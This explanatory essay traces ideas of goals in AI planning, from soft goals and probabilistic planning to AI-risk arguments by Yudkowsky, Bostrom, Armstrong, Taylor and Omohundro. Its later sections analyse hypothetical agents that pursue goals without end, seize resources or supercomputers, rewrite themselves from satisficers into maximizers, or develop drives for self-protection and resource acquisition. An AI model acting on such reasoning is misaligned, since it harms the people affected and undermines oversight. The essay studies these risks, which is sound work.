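By the end of the 1990s, this approach had become a field of its own. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) describe decision-theoretic planning as the search for plans with high expected utility rather than plans guaranteed to achieve certain goals. They add that there may be no well-defined goal state.

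### Other things being equal

Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, thought the two-valued reading misrepresented what people mean by a goal. Their example is a hungry monkey that wants bananas. The monkey may get good bananas or bad ones, quickly or slowly, and it may slip on a peel along the way. Some outcomes with bananas are surely worse than some without them, but a two-valued function ranks every outcome with bananas above every outcome without them.

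One proposal is that a condition is a goal if the agent prefers it to its opposite, other things being equal. Suppose an outcome is described by whether condition g holds and by r, the state of everything else. Then g is a goal if, for every r, the outcome (g, r) is at least as good as (not g, r).

The vase from the three-room building shows what this gains. Suppose the robot's owner assigns these values to the four possible outcomes:

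| | Vase intact | Vase broken |
|---|---|---|
| Box in office | 10 | 2 |
| Box in storeroom | 5 | 0 |

The owner wants the box in the office whether or not the vase is intact, since 10 is more than 5 and 2 is more than 0. "Box in office" is therefore a goal on Wellman and Doyle's definition, and so is "vase intact". But the owner would rather leave the box in the storeroom with the vase intact than have the box delivered and the vase broken. The two-valued function for "box in office" reverses this ranking, because it assigns 1 to the delivered box with the broken vase and 0 to the undelivered box with the intact one.

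The definition avoids the mistake because it is weaker. If an observer knows only that both conditions are goals, the best outcome is a delivered box and an intact vase, and the worst is an undelivered box and a broken vase. The observer can't rank the other two outcomes, which each satisfy one goal, against each other. Wellman and Doyle acknowledge that goals defined this way don't determine a unique choice, and that someone has to add how strongly the agent prefers each one. Newell found the same gap in the case of the princess, though Wellman and Doyle were happy to fill it with a utility function.

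Whether something is a goal can also depend on how one describes the outcomes. Wearing a raincoat is better than not wearing one in the rain and worse when it is dry, so neither wearing it nor leaving it off is a goal in general. But if one divides up the possibilities so that no two dry-weather outcomes differ only in whether one wears a raincoat, only the comparisons in the rain remain, and wearing a raincoat counts as a goal. Wellman and Doyle suggest avoiding this problem by looking for a more basic description, such as "I am dry".

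A more serious loss for planning is that, on Wellman and Doyle's definition, two conditions can form a goal together when neither is a goal alone. GPS and STRIPS both split a goal into parts and pursue them separately. An owner who wants a truck both fueled and loaded may prefer an unloaded truck with no fuel to an unloaded truck with a full tank, since the fuel cost money. A planner that fuels the truck and then can't load it has made matters worse, although it achieved half of what the owner asked for.

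Wellman and Doyle regard preferences as fundamental and goals as a useful approximation to them. They say that Simon's aspiration levels fit this view, because a threshold can mark a satisfactory level of utility. This is a fair account of the house seller, but it fits the job seeker less well, because Simon argued that no weighting of salary against climate exists for the thresholds to approximate. Someone can always invent a weighting that agrees with the job seeker's choices, but it would not explain how the job seeker made them.

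There is less disagreement about the practical value of goals. Wellman and Doyle grant that a goal narrows the search and gives a planner a test for when to stop, whereas maximizing expected utility seems to require much more computation.

### Coffee and mail

The translation also works in the other direction, up to a point. Many planning problems have *soft goals*, conditions that are worth something but that the plan may leave unmet. Benton, Do and Kambhampati, in *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning*, describe problems in which each soft goal has a utility for the user and each action has a cost. The best plan is the one with the highest *net benefit*:

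net benefit = total utility of the goals achieved − total cost of the actions

In this kind of problem, the planner has to choose which goals to pursue as well as how to reach them. Keyder and Geffner (2009) proved in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* that any such problem can be rewritten as a classical planning problem, in which every goal is required and the planner only has to find the lowest-cost plan.

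For each soft goal p, they add a new required goal, which amounts to "p is settled". The planner can settle p in two ways:

- *Collect* p, which costs nothing but is possible only if p is true.
- *Forgo* p, which is possible only if p is false and costs as much as p is worth.

Another action, *end*, separates the real plan from this bookkeeping. After *end*, the planner can only collect and forgo, so it can't settle a goal and then return to the real plan.

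Suppose an office robot can fetch coffee, which is worth 10 and costs 4, and mail, which is worth 3 and costs 5. If the errands have nothing in common, there are four plans to compare:

| Plan | Cost of actions | Cost of forgone goals | Total cost after rewriting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Fetch coffee only | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Fetch mail only | 5 | 10 | 15 | −2 |
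| Fetch both | 9 | 0 | 9 | 4 |

After rewriting, the lowest-cost plan has a cost of 7 and fetches only the coffee. It also has the highest net benefit. The mail is worth less than the cost of the trip to fetch it, so forgoing it adds less to the plan's total cost.

The last two columns add up to 13 in every row, and the proof consists in showing that this is no accident. The total cost of a rewritten plan is the cost of its actions plus the utility of every goal it fails to achieve. The utility of the goals it fails to achieve equals the utility of all the goals minus the utility of those it does achieve. Therefore:

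total cost = cost of actions + utility of all goals − utility of goals achieved
= utility of all goals − net benefit

The combined utility of all the goals, 13 here, is the same for every plan, so a plan with a lower total cost has a higher net benefit. This also holds when the errands overlap. If the mailroom were next to the coffee machine and one trip for both cost 6, fetching both would have a total cost of 6 and a net benefit of 7, making it the best plan by either measure.

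Penalties work the same way. If a broken vase is worth −6, Keyder and Geffner's method turns this into a soft goal of +6 for the vase not being broken, and forgoing that goal adds 6 to the plan's cost. This lets a designer assign a value to the vase within classical planning, which a goal condition alone did not allow.

The rewriting proved useful in practice. Keyder and Geffner applied it to 180 problems from a 2008 competition for planners that find the best set of soft goals. An ordinary cost-minimizing planner solved 78 of the rewritten problems, while the competition's winner had solved 71 of the originals under the same limits. In a test of planners that look for good plans without guaranteeing the best, an ordinary planner found the best plan of any competitor in almost nine tenths of 110 problems, and the strongest specialized planner did so in 34. Benton and colleagues had reported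 the opposite with an earlier version of the rewriting. Keyder and Geffner attributed that result to a poor cost estimate, which led the planner to forgo every goal, and to letting the planner settle goals in any order, which needlessly increased the number of states.

The rewritten goal barely constrains the planner. When all the original goals are soft, any plan can satisfy it, including one that does nothing and forgoes everything at a cost of 13. STRIPS stopped at the first valid plan it found, so it might well have stopped there. The preference for coffee is now expressed entirely in the costs, which the planner must minimize. Keyder and Geffner's proof therefore turns one optimization problem into another, and does not show that a maximizing objective is just an achievement goal.

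Expressing maximization as an achievement goal requires a threshold. In the coffee example, "achieve a net benefit of at least 6" is a yes-or-no condition that only the best plan meets. Simon noted in 1955 that a required minimum payoff can be added to the other constraints on a plan, so that a program need only check whether all of them can be met together. The difficulty is knowing which minimum to set. In this example, the highest achievable net benefit must be a whole number from 0 to 13, because doing nothing gives 0 and no plan can be worth more than all the goals together. A planner that can tell whether a given threshold is achievable could find the highest one in at most four tests by halving the range each time. Maximizing a quantity with a known upper bound can therefore be reduced to a short series of achievement problems, although each may be hard.

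### As many as possible

Any robot's behavior can be described as maximizing some utility function, so the description can be uninformative. If we record everything a robot does in a day, we can define a function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of events and 0 to every other. The robot maximizes this function perfectly, even if it spent the day driving into a wall, but we can't use the function to predict what the robot will do the next day. Describing GPS as maximizing a utility function with two values is informative only because GPS had a goal stored in memory before it started, and anyone could use that goal to predict which results it would accept.

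The instruction to bring as many boxes as possible is harder. If the storeroom holds five boxes, there are two ways to rewrite the instruction for a classical planner. One is to require every box to be in the office, a condition that is either true or false. This works as well as the original instruction if the robot can deliver all five. If the battery lasts for only three trips, the planner finds no valid plan, whereas a robot told to bring as many as possible should bring three. The other way is to make each box a soft goal worth 1, with a penalty of 1 for each box left behind. If the robot can make three trips and the trips themselves carry no penalty, the best plan for the rewritten problem delivers three boxes and has a total penalty of 2.

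Now suppose that a machine in the storeroom can go on making boxes forever. Each box would need its own soft goal, but a STRIPS problem has a finite list of facts, so it could not include them all. Even with an infinite list, Keyder and Geffner's method would fail. Any plan delivers a finite number of boxes and forgoes infinitely many, so every plan would have an infinite total cost, and a plan that delivers a thousand boxes would rank no higher than one that delivers none.

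The utility function still ranks a thousand boxes above none, but it has no maximum, because for any plan there is another that delivers one more box. A best plan exists only if something else sets a limit, such as the battery, a deadline or costs that rise with each trip.

Haddawy and Hanks supply such limits for the goal of delivering as many tomatoes as possible. The truck can deliver at most 10 tons an hour, and deliveries after midnight are worth nothing. Their method needs a best and a worst possible value at each hour to set the scale, and the limit on deliveries provides the best. However, they let the resource part of the function be unbounded for problems in which the planner can make money.

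They also consider a goal of 100 tons of tomatoes, with no value in anything beyond that, which is an example of Simon's aspiration level. They count only the first 100 tons. Up to that point more is better, as with a maximizing objective, and beyond it an extra ton makes no difference, as with an achievement goal. A person can cap any unlimited quantity this way, but the cap changes the instruction, and it would not suit a farmer who could sell 300 tons.

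Often a limit exists but nobody knows what it is. The planner can then aim for ten boxes, then twenty if that works, and keep raising the target, much as Simon's aspiration level rises with success. Each target is an achievement goal that the planner can meet and check. But meeting one target doesn't show that the next is out of reach, and neither does running out of time before finding a plan for it.

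## When does an agent with an achievement goal stop?

STRIPS and its monitor, PLANEX, both stop when the goal follows from the facts in the model. Neither program can represent that a box is *probably* in the office. A robot that could represent this uncertainty would also need a rule for when to stop. If its rule were to choose whatever makes success most likely, it might never stop.

### The plan most likely to work

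Suppose a push moves the box nine times out of ten and otherwise tips it down a staircase, where the robot can't follow. No plan is now certain to work. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, discuss a kind of problem called MAXPROB, in which the planner looks for the policy most likely to reach the goal. Let P\*(s) be the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy offers from state s, and let T(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Then:

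P\*(s) = 1 if s is a goal state
P\*(s) = the highest value, over all actions a, of Σ T(s, a, s′) P\*(s′) otherwise

The sum runs over all states s′ that the action might lead to. A state with P\* = 0 is a *dead end*, like the state where the box is at the bottom of the stairs.

MAXPROB ignores costs. Kolobov and colleagues account for them in two ways. When failure is infinitely bad, as climbers on Everest may regard death, the planner first maximizes the probability of success and uses cost only to break ties. When failure carries a finite penalty D, as in missing a concert, the agent gives up once the expected cost of reaching the goal is D or more.

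In one example, an agent can choose an action with a cost of 1 that has a 50 percent chance of reaching the goal, or an action with a cost of 3 that is certain to reach it. If the penalty for failure is D, giving up has a cost of D and the gamble has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5D. The agent therefore gives up if D is below 2, gambles if D is between 2 and 4, and chooses the certain action if D is above 4. Kolobov and colleagues proved that every such problem has a penalty above which the agent behaves as if failure were infinitely bad. A penalty of 500 was high enough in all 21 of their test problems.

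None of these agents keeps working after it succeeds. They are unsure what their actions will do, but they always know which state they are in. Goal states are also *absorbing*, meaning an agent that enters one stays there at no further cost. P\* is 1 there, so no action can raise it. Maximizing the probability of success therefore leads to endless effort only if the agent is also unsure whether it has succeeded.

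### One more bucket

In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the scene in Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* to work out what kind of goal would let the broomstick finish. He gave the broomstick a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by 1 p.m. and 0 otherwise. This goal looks harmless because it concerns only one cauldron, and a few buckets of water are enough to achieve the maximum utility.

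Yudkowsky's broomstick maximizes expected utility, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. That probability never reaches 1, because the camera may be faulty or the record of the last bucket may be wrong. Yudkowsky cites Cromwell's rule, the advice never to assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to a claim about the world. Pouring another bucket makes it very slightly more likely that the cauldron is full, so it has a higher expected utility than stopping. There can then be an infinite series of policies, each requiring more effort than the one before and each with a slightly higher expected utility.

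Yudkowsky conceded in a 2016 talk at Stanford, transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, that a cartoon is not evidence, so the argument has to rest on its logic. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, identified the source of the problem more exactly in a 2017 talk at Google, transcribed in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. He pointed out that the broomstick gets no extra points for extra water. Its goal is bounded and simple, but the instruction to maximize expected utility makes it open-ended.

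Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* applies the same reasoning to an AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. In a passage that John Danaher quotes in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom argues that a sensible AI would never be completely sure it had finished, so it should keep making paperclips in case it had failed to make a million. This argument fits "at least a million" better than "exactly a million", since a surplus paperclip would spoil an exact count. An AI with the exact goal would do better to recount. Bostrom also imagines the AI building a huge computer to look for obscure ways it might have failed.

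### What is another check worth?

Suppose an agent is 99 percent confident that it has succeeded, success has a utility of 1, and each check halves the remaining doubt. For the last column, suppose also that each check reduces utility by 0.001.

| Check | Confidence before | Confidence after | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |
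| 3 | 0.9975 | 0.99875 | 0.00125 | 0.00025 |
| 4 | 0.99875 | 0.999375 | 0.000625 | −0.000375 |

If checks carry no penalty, the agent never stops, because the gain from another check is always above zero. If each check carries a penalty of 0.001, it stops after three. Even a very small penalty stops the agent fairly soon. At one millionth per check, it stops after 13, so a penalty a thousand times smaller adds only ten checks.

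A "check" here has to include a repair, because looking at the cauldron makes success more likely only if the agent will fix whatever it finds wrong. Looking alone may raise or lower the agent's confidence, but doesn't change it on average.

Checks can also do damage. If each one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of knocking the cauldron over for good, the agent stops after three, even if effort carries no penalty, because a fourth check is more likely to ruin the result than to save it. This leaves a gap in the argument for endless effort. As the remaining doubt shrinks, actions must be safer to be worth taking, and drastic ones tend to be risky. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, observed that an attempt to take over the world would arouse opposition and might end in defeat. An agent may still have a very safe precaution available, such as guarding the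 cauldron, but that depends on its situation and doesn't follow from the goal.

### What comes from the goal and what from the rule

The argument for endless effort needs five premises, and only two of them concern the goal.

| Premise | Where it comes from | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always has some doubt, in proportion to the evidence | Its way of forming beliefs | It stops when it is certain, as STRIPS does |
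| It always picks the action with the highest expected utility | Its decision rule | It may settle for 99 percent |
| Some action always makes success more likely | Its abilities and surroundings | It has no reason to do more |
| Effort costs nothing, or too little to matter | The goal, which doesn't mention effort | It stops when a check costs more than it gains |
| There is no deadline | The goal, which doesn't mention time | It has no reason to continue after the deadline |

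The goal "the cauldron is full" contributes to the agent's failure to stop only by omitting a limit on effort and a deadline. STRIPS goals omitted these too, but STRIPS didn't have this problem because it accepted the first plan that passed its test. The agent's decision rule matters more than the goal, since it makes the agent pursue every small improvement that the goal leaves open. A designer can therefore either add to the goal or change the rule.

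### Costs and deadlines

A penalty for each action limits effort, as the table of checks shows, but it doesn't prevent side effects that carry no penalty.

One response is to penalize the agent for every change it makes to the world. In his Stanford talk, Yudkowsky described problems with some ways of measuring these changes. The agent could count how many variables in its model an action disturbs. But once it learns about gravity, it will calculate that any movement disturbs every particle within reach, so all actions get the same penalty. It could instead measure how much the world differs from what would have happened if it had done nothing. An agent that cures cancer would then have a reason to make sure the patients die anyway, because that keeps the death statistics the same.

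An agent that stops after three checks because a fourth would lower its total utility is also still a maximizer. *How to think about satisficing* (Tucker 2016) distinguishes an agent that aims at the best but settles for less because of a competing consideration from one that settles because it wants only what is good enough. The agent that stops after three checks is the first kind, and it will resume if checking becomes less burdensome or success becomes more valuable.

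Deadlines help in a different way. In *Superintelligence 12*, her notes on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace points out that an agent with a short time horizon has less reason to invest in infrastructure or greater intelligence. An agent with ten minutes to fetch milk has no time to build a huge computer first. But a deadline limits only how long the agent works, and the agent may still do a great deal in that time. If it checked once a minute, it would reduce a doubt of 0.01 to about 0.00001 in ten minutes. The broomstick in Yudkowsky's example had a deadline of 1 p.m., and he still expected it to cause a flood.

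The goal also gives no guidance about what to do after the deadline. Nothing the broomstick does at 2 p.m. can change whether the cauldron was full at 1 p.m., so all its actions at that point, including standing still and wrecking the workshop, have the same expected utility.

### Any plan above 95 percent

The simplest change to the rule is to add a threshold, so that the broomstick may carry out any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95 instead of looking for the best one. Yudkowsky thought this produced a *task*, his word for a goal that an agent can achieve as fully as possible within a limited space and time and with limited effort. The agent from the table of checks would stop at once, because its confidence of 0.99 is already above the threshold.

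Thresholds suit achievement goals particularly well. If success has a utility of 1 and failure 0, an expected utility of 0.95 means a 95 percent chance of success. If utility is instead the number of paperclips made, and the threshold is an expected nine, a plan with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips passes because its expected number is ten, though almost nobody who wanted nine paperclips would accept it.

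A threshold's main weakness is that it forbids too little. Flooding the workshop also fills the cauldron with a probability above 0.95, so the rule permits it. According to IEET, Bostrom made a similar objection to the proposal, saying that nothing guarantees the AI would reach 95 percent in a way people would find natural. Danaher admitted he didn't know what to make of this, because it is hard to say how seriously to take such remote possibilities.

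The rule also permits waste. In Arbital's *Other-izing (wanted: new optimization idiom)*, Yudkowsky considers a policy with an expected utility of 0.98. An agent that accepts any expected utility of at least 0.95 could give itself up to about a 3 percent chance of following a policy that is certain to fail, and otherwise follow this one.

Such an agent's behavior depends on how it searches among the acceptable plans. A search that generates simple plans first would probably fill the cauldron with a few buckets and stop. A search in some other order might first find a plan that causes the flood, and it would have no reason to look further because that plan also meets the threshold. STRIPS could also choose any acceptable plan, but its few operators couldn't do much damage. Parts of the system may also maximize something even when the main goal doesn't require it. Yudkowsky's example is a subprocess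 that tries to improve memory efficiency as far as possible, regardless of the main goal.

### Could a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

A *satisficer* is an agent that accepts any option above a threshold. In October 2011, Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that an agent of this kind may not stay that way if it can rewrite its own program. His argument starts from an inequality, in which E is the expected value and U is the agent's utility:

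E(U, if a maximizer of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists)

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. So a satisficer with a complicated strategy for reaching its threshold can also reach it by becoming a maximizer that carries out the strategy. This may be simpler for a program that can easily modify itself. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers find very good rules against such tricks.

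A commenter called BruceyB described a case in which a satisficer needs to become a maximizer, in reply to the objection that a satisficer already above its threshold has no need to change. Sally is a satisficer who needs an expected nine paperclips. On a game show, she gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins the toss, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer, she would take the nine, so before the toss she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is too low. A maximizer would refuse the nine and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally therefore rewrites herself as a maximizer before the game begins.

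The example works, but it depends on Sally's threshold being nine, the highest expected number anyone can achieve in this game. If her threshold were 8.5, she wouldn't need to rewrite herself. She also wouldn't need to if she judged whole strategies instead of one move at a time, because she could commit in advance to refusing the nine. Armstrong accepted that point and replied that such a satisficer would often behave like a maximizer anyway.

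The title of Armstrong's post is therefore too strong. A threshold rule gives the agent no general motive to become a maximizer, but it doesn't stop the agent from becoming one. Yudkowsky calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, meaning that a satisficer would approve of remaining one but would also approve of becoming something else. It would also approve of building a separate maximizer to do the job. According to LessWrong's *Satisficer*, Armstrong published a post in March 2015 called "Satisficers' undefined behaviour", which describes the problem better.

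### Sampling from the better actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule that does restrict the choice among acceptable actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her work on *quantilizers*. A quantilizer starts from a distribution γ over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and then picks at random, in proportion to γ, from the top part of the ranking.

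Suppose γ consists of 1,000 equally likely ways in which a person might fill a cauldron. A 0.1-quantilizer picks one of the best 100 at random. A maximizer would always pick the best one, even if it floods the workshop.

Taylor proved a limit on the harm. Let q be the fraction of actions that the quantilizer keeps, and let c(a) be the true cost of action a, which may be missing from the utility function but is never negative. The quantilizer picks any action with a probability of at most γ(a)/q. Therefore:

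expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of acting according to γ

Unlike a threshold rule, a quantilizer limits expected harm relative to acting according to γ. A 0.1-quantilizer causes at most ten times as much expected harm, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. If people flood the workshop once in a million attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000. This limit holds even if nobody lists flooding as something to avoid, because it depends on how rarely people cause floods. It also keeps the chance of building a maximizer low, as long as γ makes that rare.

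The guarantee depends on γ. If people often do harm when they fill cauldrons, the quantilizer may do up to ten times as much, and if γ contains no action that solves the problem, the quantilizer can't solve it either. According to MIRI, Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when normal actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition weakens the limit because the factors multiply. If a dangerous plan takes three steps and the agent quantilizes each step separately, each step can become ten times as likely and the whole plan 1,000 times as likely. Kosoy's 2018 paper *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* addresses sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing a suitable policy.

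It is less clear how to produce such an agent through learning. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one participant liked the idea but said that how to train a quantilizer was an open problem.

*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes another rule, in which the simplest agents try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. If the target is a 0.95 probability of a full cauldron, a plan that guaranteed success would miss it, so the agent has no reason to keep raising its confidence. But the agent could hit the target by flooding the workshop with probability 0.95 and otherwise doing nothing. Like a threshold, the target controls only how likely success is, so the designer needs another way to control how the agent achieves it.

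## Which idea of a goal do the founding AI-risk texts use?

The enchanted broomstick had an achievement goal and a decision rule that kept it pouring water. Earlier writers on AI risk rarely separated the goal from the decision rule. Some described a machine with one job to finish, others described a machine that could always do more, and a few switched from one to the other within a paragraph.

### A purpose and a proof

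Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, published an early warning in *Science* in 1960, titled "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". He considered machines that act so fast, and with effects so hard to reverse, that people can't step in before the action is complete. He wrote that anyone who uses such a machine had better be sure that the purpose put into it is the one they really want.

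A "purpose" here could be either kind of goal. An action that is at some point complete suggests an achievement goal. So does the 1943 definition by Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow, who called behavior purposeful if it is directed toward a final condition, as when a torpedo homes in on its target. But the 1960 article also discusses a machine that learns to win war games. If the scoring rules don't match a country's real interests, the machine may win on points and sacrifice everything else, including the country. That example suggests the other kind of goal, since points are a quantity. Wiener did not need to choose between the two, because his warning was about writing down the wrong purpose, which is possible with either.

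Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave a more definite example. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, he suggested that a program set to solve the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers.

Proving the Riemann hypothesis is an achievement goal. A proof is valid or it isn't, a short one counts for no more than a long one, and the program can stop once it has checked the result. The broomstick caused its flood by continuing after it had probably succeeded, whereas Minsky's program does its damage before it succeeds. The amount of computation needed for the proof is unknown, so another supercomputer improves the program's chances. If an hour on a laptop were enough, it would not need to build anything. If no proof existed, it would never reach its goal. GPS also had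 an impossible goal in the bridges of Königsberg problem, but its search had limits, and the instruction "prove the Riemann hypothesis" sets none.

The program also needs a decision rule that favors plans more likely to succeed. A planner that accepts the first plan whose chance of success is above some threshold might start searching for a proof on the computer it already has.

### Goals with numbers attached

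The Riemann example was in circulation by 2001, when Yudkowsky replied in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* to a version in which the AI converts the Solar System into computing hardware. He wrote that the story is disturbing because everyone who hears it knows that this behavior is unfriendly, and that if programmers could build an AI that fully understood such judgments, they might not have to compromise on its design.

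His paper, a near-book-length proposal for AIs that benefit people, defines a goal as a mental image of a state of the world, or a set of states, that a mind acts to bring about. The first example is a thermostat that turns on the heat at 72 degrees and the air conditioning at 74. It steers the house toward 73 degrees, a description that fits an astronomical number of physical states, just as "the box is in the office" fits three states of the robot's world. Once the house reaches 73 degrees, the thermostat has to keep it there, but it doesn't push the temperature any higher. So a goal can be a condition to meet and still require a machine to keep working for as long as it runs.

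Yudkowsky also asked how an observer could recognize a goal. Suppose a machine adds 5 to 62, 4 to 63 and 2 to 65. The amount differs each time but the result is always 67, so 67 looks like the machine's goal, and an observer could predict that it will add 3 to 64. Like GPS, this machine removes a difference between its starting point and a target.

Then the paper attaches numbers. In one diagram, a mind can do A, which has a desirability of 23.75, or not do it, which has 8.94. It chooses A, and the gap of 14.81 becomes the value of anything that helps to bring A about. If event E has an 83 percent chance of leading to A, E becomes a subgoal with a desirability of

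0.83 × 14.81 ≈ 12.29

If one of A's consequences later becomes less attractive and A drops to 19, the gap shrinks to 10.06 and E falls to 8.35. Yudkowsky calls the final goals at the top of such a network *supergoals*. Subgoals have no value of their own, so they stop being desirable if they no longer serve the supergoal.

GPS also had a tree of goals under one main goal, but it judged subgoals by their apparent difficulty and had no measure of their value. Yudkowsky regarded subgoals as stored shortcuts that a mind with enough computing power could drop. It could instead judge every action by how much it was expected to fulfill the supergoals, which is the same as maximizing expected utility. GPS could not have dropped its subgoals, because it searched by choosing them.

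Whether the AI ever stops depends on its supergoal. Yudkowsky's working assumption was an AI that tries to fulfill people's requests and prevent involuntary harm. Such an AI can finish individual requests, but it will always have more to fulfill.

### Omohundro's chess player

Stephen Omohundro, who ran the company Self-Aware Systems, gave the utility function a much larger role. In papers and talks between 2007 and 2013, he argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would develop "drives", such as protecting itself and acquiring resources. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

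Omohundro (2007) begins his argument in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* by imagining how a self-improving system might learn chess. Programmers would give it the rules, and the goal of becoming a good player, in a formal language such as first-order predicate logic. The system would pursue the goal by simple theorem proving, simulating games and looking for regularities. In time it would discover ideas such as the fork, an attack on two pieces at once, and redesign the way it represented the board. In the 1960s, Green had given QA3 its tasks in the same kind of logic, also for a theorem prover to solve. But QA3's tasks had a clear test for success, and "becoming a good player" has none unless someone decides what standard of play is good enough.

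The same paper offers a different goal for a chess system, which is to maximize a utility equal to the total number of games it wins in the whole history of the universe.

Omohundro's *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) helps show how a pass-or-fail task can still involve numbers. He described a system that writes software from an exact statement of a problem, the probabilities of the cases it will face and a description of the hardware. The code should be provably correct and run as fast as possible on average, so speed ranks only the programs that are correct. The system must make many choices without knowing how they will turn out, such as which algorithm to use or how much effort to spend on optimizing. Omohundro used expected utility for these choices.

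His example is two programs that share a fixed amount of memory S. The first takes time T₁(s₁) if it has s₁ units of memory, and the second takes T₂(s₂). Utility is minus the total time, and it is highest when

T₁′(s₁) = T₂′(s₂), with s₁ + s₂ = S

At the best division, a little more memory would speed up either program by the same amount. Otherwise the system could gain by moving memory from one to the other. Suppose the programs take 100/s₁ and 400/s₂ seconds, where s₁ and s₂ are their shares of 30 units of memory. The best division is 10 and 20, for a total of 30 seconds, while an even split takes about 33. Omohundro applied this "resource balance principle" to hearts and lungs, companies and the storage of memories.

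With 60 units, the two programs would take only 15 seconds. Both tasks are finite and have a definite test for success, yet the system always has a use for more memory, because it is told to be as fast as possible and nothing penalizes it for using memory. Omohundro did see a limit on deliberation, since a system that thinks about how to think will at some point expect to gain more from acting than from thinking further.

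### From the likeliest success to the most wins

In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro first described rational behavior in words that fit an achievement goal. One starts with clear goals, lists the possible actions, considers their consequences and chooses the action most likely to meet the goals. He then gave the mathematical version, which is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. His 2009 slides, *Creating a Cooperative Future*, show both versions on the same page, separated by the word "Formally".

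The two versions are equivalent if utility has only two values, but they can differ with any other utility function. Suppose a chess robot can play either one game with a 90 percent chance of winning or five games with a 30 percent chance of winning each. If its goal is to win at least one game, the single game is better, because the chance of winning at least one of the five is about 83 percent. If its utility is the number of wins, the five games are better, with 1.5 expected wins against 0.9. The robot that maximizes wins also has a reason to keep looking for opponents after it wins a game, when the other robot has already achieved its goal.

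Omohundro gave his reasons for the move to utility in a short conference talk in March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The talk summarizes a paper whose abstract appears in his *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he writes that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals and to represent them as "economic utility functions". The talk starts with any system that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal and however the system was built. It then gives separate reasons for clarifying goals and for expressing them as utilities.

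A system that can rewrite itself will expect its later versions to do the same. If its goal is buried in a complicated algorithm, a rewrite might change the goal by accident, so the system has a reason to state the goal clearly. This is a good argument for an explicit goal, but it doesn't show that the goal must be a number. STRIPS already had an explicit goal, written as a formula of logic.

The argument for giving goals numerical weights starts from conflicts between goals. If designers want the chess player to play checkers as well, it has to decide before each action how to weigh one game against the other. Newell accepted that an agent's goals may leave such a choice open, but Omohundro argued that an agent without consistent weights will waste its resources.

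Omohundro's simplest example is a person who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person burns fuel driving in a circle. No utility function can represent these preferences, because each city would need a higher number than the one before it, and the first a higher number than the last. Omohundro compared the driver to a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and came back to fight it every day for a month.

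The same kind of loss can occur with chess and checkers. Suppose the robot will give up three checkers wins for one chess win in the morning, and one chess win for two checkers wins in the afternoon. It loses a checkers win every day and gains nothing. Uncertain outcomes add another kind of loss. Suppose the robot gives each horse in a two-horse race a 60 percent chance of winning. It thinks $6 is a fair price for a ticket on either horse that pays $10 if that horse wins. A bookmaker can sell it both tickets for $12 and pay out only $10.

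Omohundro called these weaknesses "vulnerabilities". Under the *expected utility theorem* as he presented it, an agent with no vulnerabilities must act as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function, using probabilities that it updates with the evidence. The economists who developed the theory started from axioms that a rational person was supposed to accept. Omohundro saw that an AI with a complicated history might not satisfy them, so he asked what it would lose by violating the axioms. Evolution and competitors remove only the weaknesses that matter in situations that arise. A self-improving system could look for the others in advance, and he expected it to eliminate as many as its resources allowed.

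### What the theorem leaves open

The LessWrong article *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximizer. An agent that is not one may lose resources in certain circumstances. Whether it should change depends on how often those circumstances arise and what resources the change would take, and calculating the expected utility of every action would take far more computation than any real agent could manage.

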